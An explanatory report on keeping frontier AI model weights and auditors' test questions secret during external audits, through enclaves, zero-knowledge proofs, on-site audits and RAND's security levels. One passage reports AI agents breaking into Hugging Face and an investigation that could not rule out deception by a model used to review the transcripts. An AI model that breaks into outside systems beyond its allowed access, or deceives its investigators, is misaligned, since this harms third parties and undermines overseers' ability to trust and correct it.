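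In August 2026 Google announced the first double-blind AI evaluation with real secrets on both sides (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses.

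AVERI decrypted the model's answers and graded them itself, so it could take away the same kind of text as any API user. The pilot protected the auditor's questions but didn't provide activations or gradients.

Both sides may also want to hide parts of their code. OpenMined's PySyft software allows this if the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Google found it too difficult to rewrite all its proprietary code to fit this rule, so some of it went unchecked. AVERI knew this and accepted it. In its announcement, Google wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" but didn't mention the unchecked code, which the November paper discloses.

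The guarantee also assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude. In this pilot, Google owned the model and provided the cloud, and its own services signed and verified the attestation. Google also had physical custody of the machine, which relied on Intel's TDX, one of the technologies that the TEE.fail attack defeated. Nothing suggests that Google looked at the questions, but AVERI still had to trust it to some extent. Because the weights never left Google's cloud, the pilot did not test whether an enclave can protect weights from an auditor who owns the hardware.

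Flash-Lite, which Trask and colleagues call a "frontier class" model, ran on a single H100, whereas the largest models need many GPUs. They took their slowdown figure of less than 5% from an NVIDIA article and did not measure it themselves. In their experience, legal agreements and code review now cause more delay than the computation. OpenMined is working with NIST on evaluations that use PySyft. Bluemke and colleagues describe an earlier plan to use the same software for outside audits of recommender systems at Twitter and Microsoft.

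### A published score for a hidden model

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes using enclaves, rather than zero-knowledge proofs, to show customers that they are getting the model an auditor tested. An enclave runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, with fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions. When a customer later uses the model in another enclave, each answer comes with signed evidence that the model with that score produced it.

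The enclave hides the auditor's questions from the developer and the weights from the auditor. Only one overall result leaves the enclave during the audit, far less information than AVERI received. This limit matters because the auditor's code is also secret, so the developer can't check it for attempts to copy the weights.

The prototype ran a compressed version of the open model Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. Schnabl and colleagues sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The accuracy figures in the table are for MMLU, the multiple-choice test mentioned earlier.

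| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens (US dollars) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 CPU cores, 4-bit weights | 1.84 | 5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 CPU cores, 4-bit weights | 2.04 | 2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, GPU, 16-bit weights | 202 | 0.12 | 58.9% |

By the prices in the paper's table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's summary gives 2.2 times the cost of a CPU and 21.7 times that of a GPU, but the second figure compares an ordinary CPU with a GPU. Most of the extra cost comes from using a CPU. The newer GPUs that Asad and Grunseid tested lost only a few percent of their speed in confidential mode.

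Compression also means that auditors test a model slightly different from the one the developer would want to sell. The enclave can certify that it made the compressed copy from the full model, but not that the two behave alike.

The scheme also requires everyone to trust Amazon's hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on enclaves from several makers, so that people can choose which result to believe. This would reduce the danger of a false score but increase the risk of a leak, because breaking any one enclave would expose the weights and the questions.

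### Lending a model to an untrusted host

Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes a tool for lending a model to someone the owner doesn't trust. Mithril, a security company, built it with the institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. An auditor who insisted on using its own machines would need something similar, though this isn't an audit tool.

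The borrower runs an enclave on its own infrastructure, and the owner sends the weights once the enclave passes attestation. Before each answer, the enclave checks with the owner's server that the borrower has queries left. If the owner switches that server off, the enclave stops answering. The borrower can keep every answer and use them to imitate the model, but the query limit caps how many it can collect.

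The demonstration used COVIDNet, a medical image classifier, so it is weak evidence about frontier models. It was also designed for Intel's SGX on third-generation Xeon processors, a combination that the WireTap and Battering RAM attacks affected. Those attacks require physical access to the machine, which the borrower would have.

### Zero-knowledge audits

Waiwitlikhit et al. and South et al. proposed audits based on zero-knowledge proofs in 2024. The developer could prove a model's score on a test, for example, without revealing the weights, and the auditor wouldn't have to trust a chip maker.

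However, the developer normally has to run the test to produce the proof, so it sees the questions. The auditor also has to choose the exact questions in advance, which doesn't suit an investigation where one finding leads to the next. Tlaie and Farrell say it is not yet clear whether these methods will work for the largest language models. The reported speed for a model with 13 billion weights is up to 15 minutes per pass, so a test with 500 one-token answers could take five days.

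### Work on the developer's premises

Developers can avoid most of this technology by having auditors work on site. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries already use, including document review rooms, escorts, background checks, accounts that expire automatically, and a ban on connecting outside devices to the network. Brundage and colleagues add that a company could show the most sensitive information to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. They point out that companies already share secrets on controlled terms with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers.

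These measures probably protect weights better than they protect ideas. Nobody can memorise billions of weights, but Charnock and colleagues warn that an auditor who works for several developers may carry knowledge of one company's methods to another.

Tlaie and Farrell preferred on-site audits for security but considered them unworkable as a general system in 2025. Governments may see foreign inspectors as spies, and AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. They thought voluntary visits were already possible.

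OpenAI hosted such a visit in 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, and METR published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They studied about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The visit was planned for two days, and the team at first had only about 285 transcripts, but OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more data after they raised questions and noted gaps.

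The terms also limited the investigation to seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The team could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems directly. OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. It also limited quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to thirty, although the private version contained more than a hundred. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes the removal.

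The investigators also could not query the main model involved. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. The team relied on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most of the reading, though that model had also taken part in the incident. METR acknowledges that it could not rule out deception by GPT-5.6 Sol.

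The team was already on OpenAI's premises, and the main restrictions concerned which questions it could ask and what it could publish, so better encryption would not have solved most of these problems. METR admits it considered how its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, though it stands by its conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation would require running every model involved, interviewing staff and using AI to search the training data for similar incidents.

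### Why developers refuse

Frontier weights are expensive to produce and may have dangerous uses, and Trask and colleagues say that outsiders struggle to obtain them without close ties to the developer. Developers also worry about risks other than theft. An auditor who fine-tunes a model and studies its safety filters learns how to get around them, and leaked findings would help criminals. A dishonest auditor could use a version without refusals to plan a cyberattack. Alarming results could damage the company's reputation, and a long audit takes up staff time and can delay a release.

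Charnock and colleagues reply that access through an interface can keep auditors from obtaining the weights, while contracts and security procedures reduce the other risks. Common standards and a dedicated contact person would save staff time. They also note that companies often agree to outside tests that no law requires, which suggests that the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks. These measures protect the weights better than they protect knowledge of a model's weaknesses, because an enclave can hide the weights from an auditor, but the purpose of the audit is to find the weaknesses.

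Goyal and colleagues suggest a trade in which auditors accept less access in return for more queries and computing power. The auditor would have lost very little by this trade in their fairness test, but it would have failed in the manipulation test, because no number of queries made up for seeing only the model's predictions.

All these arrangements depend on the developer's consent. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (September 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, raising fears in the UK that only Washington would review frontier models. Even serious incidents don't always create a legal duty to involve outsiders. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's AI safety law, which defines a "critical safety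 incident" narrowly.

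## What frontier weight security demands

Auditing a model on the developer's own premises protects the weights only as well as the developer protects those premises. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, examines how strong that protection would need to be. It draws on interviews with about thirty specialists from government, AI companies and the security industry, and lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and military takeover. It also defines five security levels, now widely used to compare developers.

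### RAND's five levels

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups and the company's own staff | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | 4 |
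| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. An independent layer is one that should still hold if every other layer has failed.

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much effort the attacking state makes. According to RAND, the leading states can each carry out more than a hundred SL4-type operations a year, but only a handful at the level SL5 is meant to stop. A frontier model might well be valuable enough to be the target of one of that handful.

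RAND presents its lists of measures as a rough guide, not a standard. The specialists largely agreed on the two lowest levels but disagreed widely on the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

### Limits on outgoing data

One of RAND's measures limits how much data can leave, since weights are very large and answers are small. At SL4, all the network connections leaving the protected machines should together carry no more data per year than about 5% of the size of the weights. The limit should be physical, for example a cable that can't carry data any faster, so that an intruder who controls the software can't lift it.

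A thief may not need the whole file. Models often work well with each weight rounded to 4 bits, and part of a model may be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the real one. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 2 terabytes, so the developer would count it as 200 gigabytes and allow 10 gigabytes out per year:

$$\frac{10{,}000{,}000{,}000\ \text{bytes}}{31{,}536{,}000\ \text{seconds}}\approx 317\ \text{bytes per second}$$

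At about four bytes per token, that is roughly 80 tokens of plain text per second, which would be enough for an auditor or a small office but far too little for a commercial service with thousands of simultaneous users. The specialists RAND interviewed argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them an excellent defence with little effect on legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and severely disruptive.

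The limit doesn't prevent distillation, which uses only permitted answers. RAND adds that the approach could stop working if much smaller models became dangerous.

### RAND's conditions for confidential computing

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) enter RAND's scheme at SL4, where developers should use them "when available". The specialists overwhelmingly agreed that they were the next important step in protecting weights. But RAND sets three conditions:

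- The TEE has to withstand physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights has to originate inside the TEE and never leave it.
- The TEE may run only signed code that somebody has audited, and this code may output nothing except the model's response.

In 2024, RAND noted that GPU TEEs did not meet the first condition. In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues reported in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that commercial chip makers still excluded physical attacks from their threat models. Turning on confidential mode on today's GPUs therefore gives a developer some protection but doesn't meet RAND's requirements for SL4.

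For SL5, RAND suggests a sealed device modelled on the hardware security modules that protect the internet's most important signing keys. The weights would exist only inside the device, which could run and fine-tune the model but would be prevented by its hardware from ever outputting them. RAND says the enclosure should meet "Security Level 6" of the American standard FIPS 140-3. That standard has only four levels, so the intended requirement is unclear, though RAND also recommends asking national security agencies for advice. Nobody sold such a device for AI at the time, and RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible".

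### Work on the highest level

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 whose participants include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years, and a budget of up to $1 billion.

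The draft puts the weights in "weight enclaves", each a group of machines in a single building with no connection to any outside network. Code that needs the weights runs there after testing and signing, and everything else runs in a larger network that is also cut off from the internet. Hardware limits the data leaving each enclave. A developer could save capacity by removing the model's long reasoning before an answer leaves. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media, which might prevent training one model across several sites.

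The buildings would follow US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, with shielding against stray radio signals and entry chambers that stop one person from following another in. Nobody could enter the protected area alone. The chips would need tamper protection wherever they handle unencrypted data, including the processor cores and memory, and might erase that data when they detect an attack. Chip makers take years to add such features, so developers have to request them well in advance.

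The draft is written mainly for a company whose models do AI research internally, and it prohibits publicly accessible systems on the protected network. It does not show how to offer the same model to the public at SL5, let alone run it in a customer's building.

Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that private companies can vet their own staff well enough against a hostile state. RAND had likewise expected SL5 to require help from the national security community. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national effort in the United States to reach that level.

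### Where the leading developers stand

The leading developers appear to be well short of SL5. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report of 4 December on security reviews that put Anthropic and OpenAI "at or just below level three". *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) gives it as below level 3.

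This is second-hand and comes from anonymous sources, but it is consistent with Anthropic's stated aims. An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing catastrophic risks, required strong protection at one level against "non-state attackers" who try to steal weights. In version 3, published in 2026, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic thinks some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, since it might otherwise fall behind. GovAI gives a RAND security level as one example.

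Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the industry-wide recommendations include SL4 and protection against insiders, including the chief executive. He approves of the recommendation but objects that if safety requires SL4, anything less at Anthropic is presumably not enough. Anthropic's argument explains why it might not want to act alone, but it does not make the weights harder to steal.

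Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that both companies are also recruiting from American intelligence agencies to counter foreign espionage. RAND recommended such experience for SL4, suggesting at least ten people with practical knowledge of capable state hackers.

### Anthropic's confidential-inference design

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), describes how a developer could use TEEs to run a model on someone else's machines. The design involves the model's owner, the customer who supplies the prompts, and a service provider that runs the hardware. None of them has to trust the others with its secrets, and the design assumes that an attacker may control everything outside the TEE.

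The owner encrypts the model so that it can be kept in ordinary cloud storage, and releases the decryption key only after attestation. To protect that key in transit, a program inside the TEE creates a temporary public and private key and includes the public key in its attestation. The owner's key server encrypts the decryption key with that public key, so only the program that holds the private key can recover it.

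The program contains no secrets, so all three parties can inspect its source code. They also need to know that the running program matches that code, because whoever compiles it could add something that leaks the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a build process that always produces identical output from the same code, so each party can compile the program and compare the results.

The location of the key server involves a difficult choice:

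| Location | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own key service | Easy to connect to the TEE | The provider, or a thief who takes over the owner's account, could change the rules and decrypt the weights |
| A machine the owner controls | The provider can't change the rules | The owner has to build it securely and protect its connection to the TEE |
| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves protected memory | Hard to build, since some TEEs have no permanent storage |

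RAND's conditions for SL4 effectively require the key server to be inside the TEE. But an owner with its own key server can stop the service by refusing to send the key the next time the machine starts. If the key stays in the customer's TEE, the owner needs another way to do this, such as the query check in the Mithril tool described earlier.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that physical attacks on the hardware could expose the weights, and that anyone who stole the keys that sign attestations could forge one. TEE.fail demonstrated such a theft four months later. An old version of the program with a known flaw could also let an attacker in if the owner forgot to withdraw its access to the key. The design protects a finished model only while it is running, and doesn't cover training, backups or the connections between GPUs, so an attacker could still steal the weights from an unprotected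 backup.

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to decrypt the weights, but a footnote excludes it as not yet mature enough for the scale and speed of AI inference. The measurements reported earlier support that decision.

### Closed models in a customer's building

Pattern Labs and Anthropic list deployment on a customer's premises as one use of their design. Developers have started to sell such deployments. Google and NVIDIA announced in April 2025 that customers would be able to run Gemini in their own data centres, on Blackwell machines with confidential computing. The Amazon and Anthropic service mentioned earlier followed in December 2026.

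In *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, Pogorelec (2026) writes that customers increasingly insist on running valuable frontier models on infrastructure they control, including "sovereign clouds" that stay within a country's legal borders. A contract can forbid the customer to copy the weights and let the developer inspect the machines. But once the weights leave the developer's servers, the contract cannot prevent a breach, and the developer can seek penalties only for breaches it discovers.

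In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard meant to turn such terms into technical conditions. The developer signs a list of conditions that the customer's machine must meet. Each time the protected program starts, it requests a single-use challenge from a key broker. The CPU (and the GPU, if the developer requires it) signs evidence that ties the challenge to the running software and to a key for encrypting the broker's reply. If the evidence meets the conditions, the broker sends the key that decrypts the weights. The developer can withdraw access later if the conditions change.

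An OPAQUE executive said that, unlike existing products, the standard "protects the model from the customer". The public demonstration does not show this, because it runs the broker and the protected program together in one ordinary process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 accompanying tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on the GPU. Passing them shows that the program follows the standard's rules, but not that any chip protects the weights.

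OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. This is better evidence that the protocol works on real hardware, but the machines were in large cloud companies' data centers, not with a customer who might want to steal the model. Pogorelec also points out that a signature made with a key stolen from the hardware looks the same as one the hardware made. Withdrawing access prevents later deliveries of the model's key but doesn't help if the customer has already copied the weights.

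### When a state hosts the model

If the customer is a foreign government that has its own data centre and laboratories and does not intend to keep its promises, several of the assumptions behind the published schemes fail at once.

The chip makers' exclusion of physical attacks is the first to fail, for the reasons given earlier. The industry group that defines confidential computing aims only to make theft "not an economically or logically viable attack". That may be a reasonable goal against a dishonest employee, but the SL5 Task Force assumes a state might spend a million times what the TEE.fail equipment cost. The Weight Custody Manifest and the design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic also depend on the hardware's signing keys staying secret, so one stolen key could defeat either.

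RAND's physical measures, such as guards, searches and visitor logs, depend on the developer controlling the building. At SL4, RAND requires that third parties never have access to the weights or the protected machines, which rules out an ordinary deployment in a customer's data centre. The developer could send its own guards, but the host government could arrest them or seize the building. RAND warns that a company will find it much harder to protect weights in a country whose intelligence services use state power at home.

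A limit on outgoing data would help even less. The host owns the cables and could replace them, and a thief who reads the memory inside the building doesn't need to send anything through them.

The tamper protection proposed for SL5 addresses this problem most directly, since a chip that erases its secrets when someone opens it needs no guard. But this protection does not yet exist in the form the draft specifies, and the draft assumes that the chips will be in a building the developer controls. Homomorphic encryption and multiparty computation would avoid the problem in principle, but both are too slow for a frontier model.

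For now, a developer should probably assume that a determined state can eventually obtain the weights of any model the state hosts. The developer could still let such a state host a model whose theft would be tolerable, and provide its most capable models only through a remote connection.

### When rival states check each other's models

Two rival governments might agree to limit their most capable models, and each would then want to check the other's. Each has to assume that the other will cheat. The state that owns a model wants to keep its weights secret, while the inspecting state wants to keep its test questions secret and needs to know that the model it tested is the one its rival really uses.

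If the model's owner houses the machine, the weights are as safe as they were before, but the inspectors have to trust hardware that their rival controls. The owner could use a stolen signing key to forge an attestation, then read the inspectors' questions or substitute a weaker model. If the inspectors house the machine, they could steal the weights. The assumption that nobody attacks the hardware fails in both cases.

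The chip maker may not be neutral either, since a Chinese inspector would have to trust American companies. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who can alter a chip during manufacture can bypass all its other protections.

Zero-knowledge proofs would let the owner keep the weights at home without either state having to trust a chip. But they have the drawbacks described earlier, and they can't show that the owner doesn't have a more capable model elsewhere.

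Multiparty computation assumes that the parties won't collude, which is believable between rival states because the owner doesn't want to combine its secrets with the inspector's. But the two states would also need protection against cheating, and even the versions without that protection are impractical at frontier size.

Inspectors may also learn more than the result of a test. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposed a separate set of five security levels for the techniques and know-how behind AI models. This knowledge is harder to isolate than weights, and someone can reveal some of it in a short conversation or by leaving a screen visible. An inspection could therefore keep the weights safe but still help the rival build a better model of its own.

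Nuclear inspectors deal with a similar lack of trust partly by putting seals on containers and equipment in the host country. A seal shows that somebody has opened a container, but doesn't prevent it. This can work because a state needs time to turn diverted material into a weapon, and other governments can respond in the meantime. Seals could also help AI inspectors detect tampering by a machine's owner. They would do much less to protect the owner from inspectors copying its weights, because the inspectors could already be running the model by the time anyone found the broken seal.

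### Why a leak is permanent

A company can change a stolen password or cancel a stolen signing key, but it cannot disable stolen weights. Releasing a better model or deleting one stolen copy leaves any other copies usable. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers "lose control" once weights are public. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that had been among the most capable of their time.

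A thief also avoids nearly all the expense of making the model. RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while generating a thousand tokens with a finished model costs less than half a cent. At that price, a billion tokens would cost under $5,000.

An attacker can store encrypted weights until a way to read them appears, a risk that Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "harvest now, decrypt later". Standard file encryption with long keys should hold up well against quantum computers, but many older methods for sending keys over a network would not. Someone who had recorded the network traffic when a key was sent by one of those methods could one day recover the key, even if the developer had since switched to a better method.

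The weights will probably lose commercial value as newer models appear, but a model that can help someone make a biological weapon will remain dangerous as long as that weapon would work. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest connecting the key server only when a TEE needs to decrypt the weights, which gives an intruder fewer chances to steal the key.
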